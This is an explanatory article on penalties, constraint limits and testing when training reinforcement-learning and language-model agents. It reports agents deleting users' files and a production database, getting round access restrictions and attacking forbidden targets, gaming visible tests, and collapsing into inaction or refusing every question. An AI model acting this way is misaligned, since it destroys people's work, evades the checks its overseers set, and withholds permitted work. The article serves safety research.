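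A limit on average harm also lets safe runs offset harmful ones. In the post's example, an agent that starts on the left can make a harmful move that increases its reward, while runs that start on the right offset that harm in the average. If the agent starts on the left four times in five, it must avoid the move in three out of four of those runs. If it starts there only half the time, it can make the move every time, even though each move is just as bad for the people it harms.

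The zero gap also depends on knowing the transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a small case in which the limit must hold for every transition probability within a range. In that case, the gap is zero only if the range shrinks to a single value.

### Can one reward express a limit?

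A designer who allows one breakage in five would rank "always long" above "always short", which exceeds the limit. The designer would also rank "short one trip in ten" above "always long", because it stays within the limit and returns 11.4 instead of 11. No fixed weight gives both rankings, because the first requires λ above 4 and the second requires λ below 4.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) rank policies that miss the threshold by how close they come to it, and policies that reach it by their task return. They prove that no single reward, however it is designed, reproduces this ranking unless every policy meets the threshold, none goes beyond it, or the two quantities already rank all policies the same way. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) traces the difficulty to the axioms behind a single reward. The vase preferences violate one of these axioms,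 independence, which requires that a preference between two options not reverse when each is mixed with the same third option.

This result is limited because it requires the reward to rank all policies correctly. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that some reward can always make a particular non-random policy come out best. They ask for the whole ranking because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the flawed ones correctly. That is a fair reason, but a designer who can test the final policy against the limit may not mind how the reward ranked the others. However, the designer would already need to know the chosen policy to write a reward for it.

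### Experiments with hand-set weights and limits

In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches on a video-game task. An agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 percent of the time, staying out of lava 99 percent of the time and keeping some energy 99 percent of the time. They tried seven values for each penalty weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent on every combination.

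| Requirements | Training runs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many did the task well |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 met both and did the task well |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None met all three and did the task well |

Roy and colleagues then wrote the requirements as limits on how often each event happens, and used the Lagrangian method to set the weights. This worked for each requirement alone. With five at once, the agent fell into the inaction trap again, meeting all five requirements but failing the task entirely. When they added a requirement that the agent reach its goal in 99 percent of runs, it met all six. It learned faster when the weight on this added requirement also applied to the main reward. In a larger game world, an agent trained with this method learned to meet four limits within 50 million steps.

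This is good evidence that searching for weights gets hard as the number of harms grows, but weaker evidence that limits are inherently better than penalties. The grid was coarse, with seven values per weight. Its agents trained for 3 million steps, while the five-limit agents trained for 10 million, and the hand-tuned agents received no extra bonus for success.

Ramirez and colleagues ran a finer sweep, though on a classification task rather than reinforcement learning. They required a classifier's average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70 percent. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the Lagrangian method, 15 hit it, with 84 percent accuracy, compared with 74 percent for the penalty weight that came closest. They concede that some weight between 1 and 2.15 might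 well work. The Lagrangian method's advantage is that its step size can be wrong by a factor of a thousand and still lead to the right answer. It took about 5 percent more computing time per run.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei ran the largest early test in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used Safety Gym to train simulated robots in 18 cluttered environments, with a limit of 25 units of harm per run. PPO and TRPO are standard training algorithms, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO) computes a new weight at each update. The table gives averages relative to PPO with no limit.

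| Method | Task return | Harm above the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The Lagrangian agents nearly kept to the limit but lost most of the task return. On the four-legged robot, PPO with the Lagrangian method got no task return. The benchmark *GUARD* (2023) later also found that Lagrangian methods were the safest and that CPO did better at the task.

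Safety Gym, which people often cite in favour of limits, did not test an agent with a fixed penalty. Its unconstrained agents trained on a reward that left out the harm. *ROSARL* (2023) partly addresses this by testing an agent with a penalty that is computed by an algorithm and replaces the reward at every unsafe step. In one of the original Safety Gym tasks, this agent explored more safely than the Lagrangian and CPO agents, but it struggled to earn reward while avoiding unsafe states. The comparison is uneven because the other agents were allowed to use up their limit of 25 units.

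### The costs of a limit

Somebody still has to choose d, and a limit ignores any harm below it. If the vase is worth 6, the robot that breaks it on one trip in five has an average true return of 11.8 − 1.2 = 10.6, less than the 11 it would get by always taking the long route. In the second building, where the long route is locked, the same limit stops four deliveries in five, although each would have been worth 9. The method's weight would stay around 4 in the first building and 15 in the second, for the same vase. A fixed λ of 6 leads to the right choice in both. A penalty is therefore the better tool when the value of a harm is known, as with the dollar values for road deaths.

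The argument for a limit applies to harms where people know how much is acceptable but not how heavily to penalize it. Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, a level of harm below which further reductions no longer make the system usefully safer. They add that a designer can't work out the right penalty weight from a safety requirement without training the system. Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for soft preferences and limits for requirements that nobody may trade away. Their most practical reason is accountability, since lowering a penalty weight has the same effect as raising a limit but can pass for routine tuning, while raising a limit is a visible decision.

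Training with a moving weight can also go wrong. On the cosine problem, the plain Lagrangian method doesn't converge, and Ramirez and colleagues had to damp the updates. If an agent can't meet the limit at all, the weight keeps growing. When Roy and colleagues showed this by forbidding an agent to touch the ground, its learning collapsed. They fixed the problem by making the weights, including the one on the main reward, add up to 1.

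Researchers are still trying to stop the penalty weight from oscillating. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent violates its limits when the weight reacts too slowly. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller from engineering to reduce the swings. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) address weights that jump between extremes, and their agents met the average limit in all six settings they tested. Setting a separate weight for each state would protect individual situations and not just the average, but it makes the problem worse. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a network that learns such weights can penalise safe places near a hazard and forget penalties still needed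 elsewhere.

Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that stays within a limit during training may exceed it in use, though a penalty has the same weakness. Neither covers harms the designer didn't list. A ban on breaking the vase would send the robot through the garden, as the penalty did.

Ray and colleagues respond to the objection that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward to the limits. They argue that people can teach an agent its limits as they can teach it a reward, and that limits should transfer better between tasks. A rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for teaching the robot to assemble another. They offer this as a conjecture, and their experiments don't test it.

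## Penalising harmful actions when training language-model agents

A language model can work as an agent if another program runs each command it writes and returns the result, which the model uses to write the next command. Developers often train such agents with a reward that an automatic test computes at the end of the task, such as 1 point if the software the agent repaired passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. A reward like this has no term for harm.

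In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) consider an agent that phones companies to settle people's bills. It shouldn't call outside business hours, call anyone who has asked not to be called, or skip a bank's identity checks. A settled bill earns the same reward whether or not the agent followed these rules. Breaking them often makes a settlement quicker or easier to reach, so training favours breaking them, as it favoured the short route past the vase.

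### Scoring each attempt against its group

Many developers now use group-relative training. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the training program gives each attempt a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group spread

The spread is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and some versions don't divide by it. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If every attempt gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

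Suppose a model makes four attempts to fix a bug and they all fail. The designer subtracts λ points for a destructive act.

| Attempt | Task reward | Advantage, task reward only | Reward with penalty | Advantage with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the code and tries a repair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stops immediately | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Deletes a folder | 0 | 0 | −λ | −1 |
| Overwrites the tests | 0 | 0 | −λ | −1 |

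Everything the model learns from this group comes from the penalty. It learns to avoid the two destructive acts, as the designer wanted, but training also encourages stopping immediately as strongly as trying a repair. Making λ small doesn't prevent this, because λ cancels when we divide by the spread. Without the division, the size of λ matters, but the model still learns only from the penalty.

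If the first attempt had succeeded and earned 1 point, with λ at 0.1, the four advantages would be about 1.7, −0.4, −0.6 and −0.6. Training would then make stopping immediately less likely. The danger is therefore greatest early in training and on hard tasks, when whole groups fail.

A similar problem arises when every attempt in a group succeeds. If the only reward is for completing the task, every attempt gets an advantage of zero, including those that broke the rules, so training doesn't discourage an agent that has mastered its task from breaking them.

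Li and Shi tested the case where every attempt fails, using real software bugs that were too hard for their 8-billion-parameter model. With only the task reward, the model took about 1.5 productive actions per attempt throughout training. When they added penalties for repeating a failed command or editing without testing, and credits for running tests and making edits, it took 6.5 in one training run and 11.4 in another. Li and Shi concede that part of this rise was built in, because the credits rewarded those actions. The penalised behaviour also fell, which the credits don't explain, but the model still fixed essentially no bugs.

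### A rule checker alongside the task reward

RLVP keeps the task reward and adds an ordinary program that checks the current state and each proposed action against fixed rules before the action takes effect. If the action breaks a rule, the agent loses λ points. If it meets an outstanding obligation, such as checking a customer's identity before changing an account, the agent gains β points.

The penalty applies only to the text of the offending command, so training makes that command less likely in that situation without discouraging the useful steps around it. The method normalises the penalty and the task reward separately before combining them, so that neither dominates. The designer adds a few scripted examples of correct behaviour at the start of training and phases out the penalty once the agent nearly always complies.

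Li and Shi tested agents built on models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks. Agents trained only on the outcome broke a rule in nearly every attempt at a task. With RLVP, agents broke rules in almost no attempts, and task success stayed high.

The next experiment used TerminalBench, a set of tasks in which the agent runs real commands in an isolated computer environment. The rules covered destructive commands, such as deleting a directory tree or dropping a database. The model had 4 billion parameters, and the figures are averages over five training runs.

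| Measure | Task reward only | With RLVP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task success | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

Violations per episode fell by about 82 percent. Relative to the work done, they fell even more, from almost one per productive action to one per twenty. The agent didn't become idle. The small difference in task success is well within the variation between runs, but success was so low that a penalty couldn't have reduced it much. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the same rules would affect a capable agent that usually finishes its work.

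### How a penalty leads to inaction

In another experiment, a 30-billion-parameter model was trained to prove theorems. It lost points for every faulty proof step and gained nothing for a finished proof. Its success rate fell to essentially zero in all three training runs. With only penalties to learn from, the model fell into the inaction trap, just as the parcel robot would never leave its dock if it earned no reward for deliveries.

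The result on airline customer service is more useful because its rules looked sensible. One of them told the agent to confirm before calling the booking system. The easiest way to avoid breaking that rule was to make no risky calls, and within a handful of training rounds the agent had stopped making them. Rules taken from the airline's own procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, didn't cause this collapse, but they didn't improve on the task reward alone either. In one comparison, training reward reached 0.50 with the task reward alone and 0.35 with rules about which changes the airline permits. Li and Shi explain that such rules can exclude forbidden changes but can't identify the change a particular customer wants.

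They draw four design rules from their experiments:

1. Penalise a specific action that a program can check, and never a lack of progress. An agent can avoid every unproductive step by taking no steps.
2. Keep the task reward as the main reason to act, and never train on a penalty alone.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the correct action.
4. Make sure the agent can discover the correct action, and that it can't earn the credit or escape the penalty by a trick.

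Two experiments support the fourth rule. In one, an agent had to read an access file and request permission before it could write to a protected file. If it skipped a step, the system reported success but wrote nothing. No agent trained on rewards alone learned the procedure, because a credit can't reinforce an action the agent never tries, but a single demonstration was enough to teach it.

In the other, the model itself judged whether it had followed the rules. The agent averaged 0.94 violations per episode and never completed its task, compared with 0.38 violations and a success rate of 0.33 under the fixed rules. Li and Shi blame the judge's false alarms, which occurred at a rate of about 6 percent. But the fixed rules weren't reliable here either. Their success rate had a standard deviation of 0.47 over three runs, which is what one perfect run and two complete failures would give.

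A designer using RLVP still has to write the rules by hand, and any harm the rules leave out goes unpenalised. Li and Shi offer a partial remedy. On a set of file-handling tasks, they replaced their rules with three general ones based on error codes and on labels for each tool (whether it observes, changes, verifies or finishes something). The agent learned about as quickly as before, but the test measured only learning speed, not whether the general rules prevented harm. The paper contains no test on live telephone calls. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents of the kind the paper describes.

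### When several penalties add up

Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to write social media posts about news articles. Its reward depended on how closely a post resembled popular earlier posts, and was typically between 0.1 and 0.8. After about 100 training steps, the model began to write only the article's title and a link every time. All eight attempts in a group then earned the same reward, so training no longer pushed the model in any direction, which explains why it kept writing such posts but not why it started.

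The researchers added penalties for sameness and then for repetition, and ended up with five kinds that could apply together. The model responded by copying its prompt, and later the standing instructions it had received during training. Copying had its own penalty of 0.2 to 0.3 points, but an original post might incur several penalties at once, so copying could still be the safer choice.

The paper's figures for this episode are inconsistent. The listed penalties are 0.2 to 0.3 for copying, 0.1 for sameness, 0.15 to 0.2 for repetition, 0.2 for suspicious patterns and 0.2 for an empty post, for a total of 0.85 to 1.00. Krishnan and Evans give 0.85 as the total that overwhelmed the reward, but a few lines later they give it as the total after the repair, down from 2.8. Perhaps the list shows the reduced penalties, since a drop from 2.8 to 0.85 matches their statement that they cut penalties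 by 60 to 75 percent. Even so, 0.85 is above their own limit for stacked penalties, half of a typical positive reward, which here would be 0.4 at most.

This evidence is anecdotal, because the model was very small and there was no controlled comparison. Designers can still check the arithmetic by adding up every penalty that one honest attempt might incur and comparing the total with the reward it would earn.

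### An error penalty that silences a model

Developers also penalise false answers. A common scheme gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, subtracts λ for a wrong one and gives 0 if the model declines to answer. If an answer has probability q of being right, its average score is

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

so the model should answer when q is above λ/(1 + λ). This is the indifference point from the driving examples, with declining to answer in place of staying parked. For λ = 4.5 it is about 82 percent.

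Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show that training can miss this threshold and produce a model that declines every question. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time on half of its questions and 20 percent of the time on the other half. With λ = 4.5, answering a question from the first half earns 0.45 points on average, and answering one from the second half loses 3.4. The model should answer the first half and decline the second. If it starts by answering everything, it averages about −1.5 points per question.

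Let p be the probability that the model answers, and let v be the internal number that controls p, so that a higher v means a higher p. Training normally includes an anchor, a term of strength β that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. Che and colleagues show that, for a single question, the push on v is proportional to

p(1 − p) × [(1 + λ)q − λ − β(v − v₀)]

where v₀ is the starting value of v. The first two terms in the brackets come from the reward and the last from the anchor.

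The same internal parameters affect v for many questions. The losses of 3.4 outweigh the gains of 0.45, so training lowers v for all of them, including the questions the model knows. If every question had its own v, the model would learn to keep answering those. The effects of the reward and the anchor on v are both multiplied by p(1 − p), which approaches 0 as p does. At p = 0.001 both effects are about 250 times weaker than at p = 0.5. A model that almost never answers gets almost no evidence that it would have been right, and the anchor no longer brings it back. Meanwhile the average training reward rises from −1.5 towards 0, so a designer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement.

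Che and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with short factual questions. They tracked 500 questions of a kind the model usually answered correctly. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. The model had not lost the knowledge, because it was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time when forced to answer. In a control experiment that differed only in removing the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that penalties on the hard questions had made the model stop answering the easy ones.

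A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast and stayed silent for about 6,000 steps, then recovered on most of the questions. The collapse may therefore be temporary, but few developers would keep training a silent model for that long.

Dividing by the group's spread causes a further error. If only one attempt in a group of G gives an answer, its advantage is √(G − 1) if the answer is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the value of λ. The penalty cancels out, as it did in the four failed bug fixes, and training behaves as though λ were 1. It then encourages any answer that is more likely right than wrong, including those with a 50 to 82 percent chance of being right, which the designer meant to discourage. The collapse doesn't depend on this error, since the experiments with the full model used a method without the division.

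Che and colleagues propose that the model answer every question during training and also report its confidence, c. Its score is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term rewards honest confidence. The weight α has to exceed 1, because otherwise the model could raise its score on some hard questions by answering them worse and reporting low confidence. The developer applies the threshold only once the model is in use, by withholding answers with low confidence. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy from 43 to 69 percent, and the share of questions answered rose from 47 percent to about 80.

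The collapse happens only when answering every question would lose points on average, so the researchers chose questions that met this condition. Two earlier projects, TruthRL and TIAR, used λ = 1 and reduced false answers without runaway refusal. Che and colleagues suggest that those projects' training questions may not have met the condition. A designer can check for it before training by having the model answer every question and seeing whether its average score is negative. The experiments used one family of models and a fixed choice between answering and declining. They therefore don't show whether an agent would collapse in the same way if it could phrase its refusals freely or worked through long tasks.

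### What developers report about coding agents

OpenAI had already used the training described earlier for GPT-5.3-Codex, in which a simulated user makes conflicting edits, on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, gives it a score of 0.75 on a test of avoiding destructive actions, compared with 0.70 and 0.66 for the two models before it. The models differed in other ways too, so the simulated user may not account for all of the improvement.

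OpenAI describes "positive reinforcement" for leaving the user's edits alone, which is a bonus rather than a penalty. In group-relative training, the two can be equivalent. Every reward is 1 point higher if attempts that spare the edits gain 1 point than if attempts that undo them lose 1 point, and subtracting the group average removes that difference. This kind of bonus can also lead to the inaction trap, because an agent that does nothing leaves the edits alone and earns the bonus. OpenAI doesn't state in the card which training algorithm it used or how large the bonus was.

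OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) adds a harder test, in which the agent has to undo its own changes after a long task while keeping the user's.

| Model | Destructive action avoidance | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

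GPT-5.3-Codex got better at avoiding destructive actions but worse on the other two measures, so a team that tracked only destructive actions would have missed the decline. OpenAI trained its agents on this kind of clean-up, and GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-5.4 at perfect reversion. However, GPT-5.5 still failed to preserve the user's work in 43 percent of these deliberately difficult cases. It is unclear from the card whether OpenAI used penalties, bonuses or both in the training.

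The clearest mention of a penalty is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which says that training does "penalize cheating and unauthorized actions" when they arise. OpenAI tested whether the training carried over to a new situation by giving models extremely hard hacking exercises with an easier but forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4 percent of attempts, while Astra did so in none. When the models met a warning or access restriction in office tasks, Sol looked for a way round it in 64 percent of attempts and Astra in 19 percent.

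In simulated workplaces designed to provoke mistakes, Sol took destructive actions in 2.9 percent of cases and Astra in 0.0 percent. Sol's rate also fell to 0.0 percent when its instructions included a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, so a written instruction prevented destructive actions in these tests as well as a new model did. OpenAI warns that finding no failures in such tests doesn't establish that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere. The card doesn't include the penalty sizes or compare Astra with and without the penalties, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the penalties contributed.

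### Agents that deleted data in use

GPT-5.6 shows how far test scores can fall short of reassuring users. Before its release in July 2026, OpenAI had found that it was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks. The investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files on his Mac, and the developer Bruno Lemos reported damage to a production database. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, a screenshot showed the model's explanation that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", which cleared the database's tables.

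A rule checker might have caught Shumer's case, since the agent ran a command that permanently deletes files. Lemos's case would be harder to catch. The agent ran integration tests, which developers do all the time, and the tests did harm because they were connected to a live database. A checker could catch this only if somebody had thought to include that connection in its description of the state.

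It is unknown whether GPT-5.6's training penalised deletions like these, or by how much. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted by Willison, said that the file deletions most commonly happened when users had given the model full access and turned off both the sandbox, which confines it to a limited area, and the automatic review of risky commands. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* lists the first remedies he announced, all outside training: updating the model's instructions, steering users towards safer permission settings, and adding safeguards to the surrounding software. An unsigned summary, Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, says that OpenAI later added reinforcement learning against destructive behaviour, but doesn't say whether this involved a penalty.

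## Testing a trained agent for a wrong penalty

Arithmetic on imagined runs catches some wrong penalties before training, but a trained agent may find behaviour that nobody imagined. If that behaviour does harm, the tester has to find out whether the reward or the training is at fault. More training helps if the agent learned badly, but makes the harm more reliable if the reward is wrong. The test has four steps:

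1. Score the agent on measures that its written reward doesn't contain.
2. For each harm, work out what the written return would have been if the same run had avoided it.
3. If the harmful run has the higher written return, correct the reward. If the harmless version does, look for the fault in the training.
4. Test again whenever the agent gets larger, trains for longer or uses a different algorithm.

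### Measures kept out of the reward

A harm that the reward omits doesn't change the agent's return, so the return can't reveal it. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts designed rewards for simplified driving tasks. The researchers judged the resulting behaviour by counting seven kinds of violation, including collisions, leaving the track and stopping. They kept these counts out of the features that the experts built their rewards from. A designer who later adds one of these measures to the reward needs a new one for testing, because the agent will then be trained on the old one.

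A test measure can be wrong too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares programs in which a language model writes a reward, trains a simulated robot on it and revises the reward after seeing the results. Each task had a reference reward that the language model didn't see. One robot, which had to scratch a simulated patient's itch, earned at least 75 percent of the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. It scored low on a separate measure of human preferences.

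A video might not have revealed this. When two of the researchers rated clips for whether the robot had done its task, their ratings correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 for simple manipulation tasks but only 0.36 for assistive ones, where much depends on forces that a camera doesn't show. Two raters are very few, but a tester who is worried about pressure should still record it, because the force on the arm doesn't depend on the raters' opinion.

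An agent can also score well by accident. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on small grid worlds with two rewards, one that the agent observes and a hidden one that measures safety. In one world, the safe behaviour is to let a certain square switch the agent off. A large Qwen model got nearly the highest possible hidden score, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square for an object to collect. The result is therefore not evidence that the model would accept being switched off if it understood what the square did.

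### Comparing a run with its edited version

When the tester finds a harm, Knox and colleagues suggest estimating the return of the run that contains it, then changing the run just enough to remove the harm and estimating the return again. If the run with the harm has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole.

Before any vase penalty, the parcel robot's short route is worth 15 points and its long route is worth 11. In the last row of the table, the long route crosses the unlisted garden, and going around the garden would add two steps.

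| Vase penalty | Observed run | Edited run | What is at fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Vase broken, 12 | Long route, 11 | The reward |
| 6 | Vase broken, 9 | Long route, 11 | The training |
| 6 | Garden ruined, 11 | Path round the garden, 9 | The reward |

The edited run has to include any extra steps needed to avoid the harm. The robot can't take the five-step path without breaking the vase, so if the tester only deleted the breakage from the log and kept the five steps, the edited run would be impossible. It would score 15, which would make the penalty of 3 seem large enough.

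People must also prefer the edited run. If the long route is locked, the agent can spare a vase worth 6 only by leaving the parcel undelivered, so the run that breaks the vase should score higher.

Single runs can mislead when harm depends on chance. Suppose the vase is worth 30 and the short route breaks it on one trip in five, but the designer set the penalty at 6. A run that breaks the vase scores 9, less than the 11 for the long route, so the reward passes the test. But over many trips, the short route averages 13.8 points under the written reward but only 9 under the true one. The tester should compare averages over many runs of each policy.

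Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers they reviewed, perhaps because the designers had already found and removed them. In the mild example they give, a racing car earned reward for staying near the centre of the track, so it stayed there even when another racing line would have been better.

If the reward is at fault, the designer can find out which term drives the behaviour by removing terms one at a time and retraining. With a vase penalty of 3, removing the cost per step makes the robot choose the long route, because that route then earns the full 20 points for the delivery and the short one earns 17. This shows that the step cost outweighs the vase penalty, but not which of the two is wrong. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) similarly notes that several workable rewards may remain after such tests, reflecting different views of the designer's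 role.

### A badly trained agent or a wrong reward

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) gives an example in which the two faults look identical. An agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid and earns 10 points for reaching the opposite corner, eight steps away. Two pits, each four steps from the start, also end the run. The agent loses 0.1 points for each step that doesn't end the run. It discounts later rewards, multiplying them by 0.95 for each step of delay.

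Normally a pit costs 10 points. Suppose a designer gives it a positive reward P by mistake. The returns from the start are

goal: 10 × 0.95⁷ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) = 6.38

pit: P × 0.95³ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) = 0.8574P − 0.2853

The two are equal at P = 7.774. Jueng trained ten agents with a pit worth 5 points and ten with a pit worth 20.

| Pit reward | Return from the pit | Return from the goal | Best policy | Trained agents |
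| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | Go to the goal | All ten go to a pit |
| 20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | Go to a pit | All ten go to a pit |

With a pit reward of 20 points, the agents follow the policy that earns the most reward. At 5 points they earn less than they could, because they fall into a nearby pit before they ever find the goal. The pit reward is a mistake in both cases, but at 5 points going to the goal is still the best policy, and an agent that explored properly would learn to do so. Jueng at first misread the 5-point case as an agent exploiting a bad reward.

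The diagnosis also depends on the discount. If each step of delay halved a reward, the threshold would drop to about 0.44, and a pit worth 5 would be the best place to end up. The tester should therefore use the same discount the agent trained with.

Jueng could calculate the best policy because the grid is tiny. In a larger task, the tester can look for a harmless policy that earns a higher return than the trained agent under the reward as written, for example by scripting one or recording a person. Finding one proves that training didn't find the best policy for that reward. A better policy may still exist even if the tester doesn't find one.

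Çağatan and Zhao trained language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four grid worlds. In one, the agents had to cross an island without stepping into the water. Most learned to walk straight into the water, because this ended the run and avoided the penalty of 1 point per step they would have incurred by wandering about. Reaching the goal scores about 45 points, far more than drowning, so this behavior does not mean the step penalty was set too high. One of the 14-billion-parameter agents did learn to reach the goal.

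In another environment, a boat earns points for crossing arrows on a circular track. The trained agents moved back and forth over one arrow, which earned them an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration, because the agents never tried a full lap. However, a larger model that completed laps without any such training earned an observed reward of only 24 and a hidden reward of 48. By these figures, better exploration would raise an agent's observed reward by only about two points, so the reward needs correcting too.

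### Nine wrong rewards and agents of growing size

The best-known study of how a wrong reward affects more capable agents is by Pan and colleagues (2022). They used simulations of traffic, a pandemic and a diabetic patient's blood sugar, plus the Atari game Riverraid. For each wrong reward, they trained neural networks of different sizes, with the largest 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

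| Task | Type of error | What was wrong | True reward fell with size | Sudden shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Weight | Acceleration penalised too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Weight | Lane changes penalised too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measure | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Speed monitored only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
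| Pandemic | Weight | Health cost too small | No | No |
| Pandemic | Measure | Political cost ignored | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Weight | Smooth movement counted too little | No | No |
| Riverraid | Measure | A penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Blood sugar | Measure | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

In four of the five declines, the true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size. One was the merging traffic example described earlier, where only the larger networks kept their car on the ramp. These drops were hard to predict from the results for small networks, so a tester can't safely extrapolate from those results to larger networks.

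In the pandemic simulation, agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before there were clear signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, which scored well under the written reward. But the public would have seen strict rules without an obvious reason for them, and the true reward included a penalty for the resulting political damage.

Pan and colleagues also found that the written and true rewards usually rose and fell together across runs, even where training on the written reward lowered the true one. The correlation was weaker after training than near the start, so a designer who measured it early would have been too optimistic.

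They then tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. Their detectors ranked a random bad policy as more suspect than a random good one 45 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the case, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Every detector they reported scored below 60 percent in at least one case.

The nine cases show that a more capable agent can do worse under a wrong reward, and that the change can be sudden. They can't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose both the errors and their sizes. They also provide little evidence that wrong weights are safer than other errors. Only one case has a wrong scope, and if the five declines had been spread at random over the nine cases, the four with wrong weights would have included at most one decline about one time in six.

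Some of the table's verdicts are also debatable. It counts the Riverraid smoothness penalty as harmless, although that penalty lowered the true reward in longer training. It also counts the underweighted acceleration penalty as harmless, but one of the researchers labelled 7 of 10 policies from what appears to be the same case "problematic".

In the blood-sugar case, the true reward is the cost of treatment to a poorer patient. Larger networks reduced the health risk but used so much insulin that the total cost rose. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reverses the roles in a version of this simulation, making health risk the true reward and the price of insulin the written one. The two studies could therefore disagree about whether the same policy failed.

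### Stronger agents in 2026

Newer experiments with language models have had mixed results. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features and revised their programs until those tests passed. They could not see other tests that combined the same features.

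All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden results, the opposite of what Pan and colleagues found, but no model eliminated it. Bad cases got worse by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. Further rounds of revision didn't reliably help. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorised the test inputs.

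The two results are compatible. A correct program passes both sets of tests, so an agent that can write one gains nothing by gaming the visible set. On the highway, holding a car on the ramp earned a higher return under the written reward than letting it merge, so a better optimiser was more likely to do it. Whether greater skill helps or hurts therefore depends on whether good or harmful behaviour earns the top score. The *SpecBench* gap also includes failures that didn't involve gaming, since combining features is hard. Its agents used the visible tests only to revise their programs, not for further training.

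In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on a flawed reward, which it could earn by passing an incomplete set of tests without solving the problem. Its pass rate on those tests rose to 86 percent. On the complete tests, its pass rate peaked at 49 percent after about 100 training steps and then fell to 12 percent. A team that tested the model only at step 100 would have thought the reward was working.

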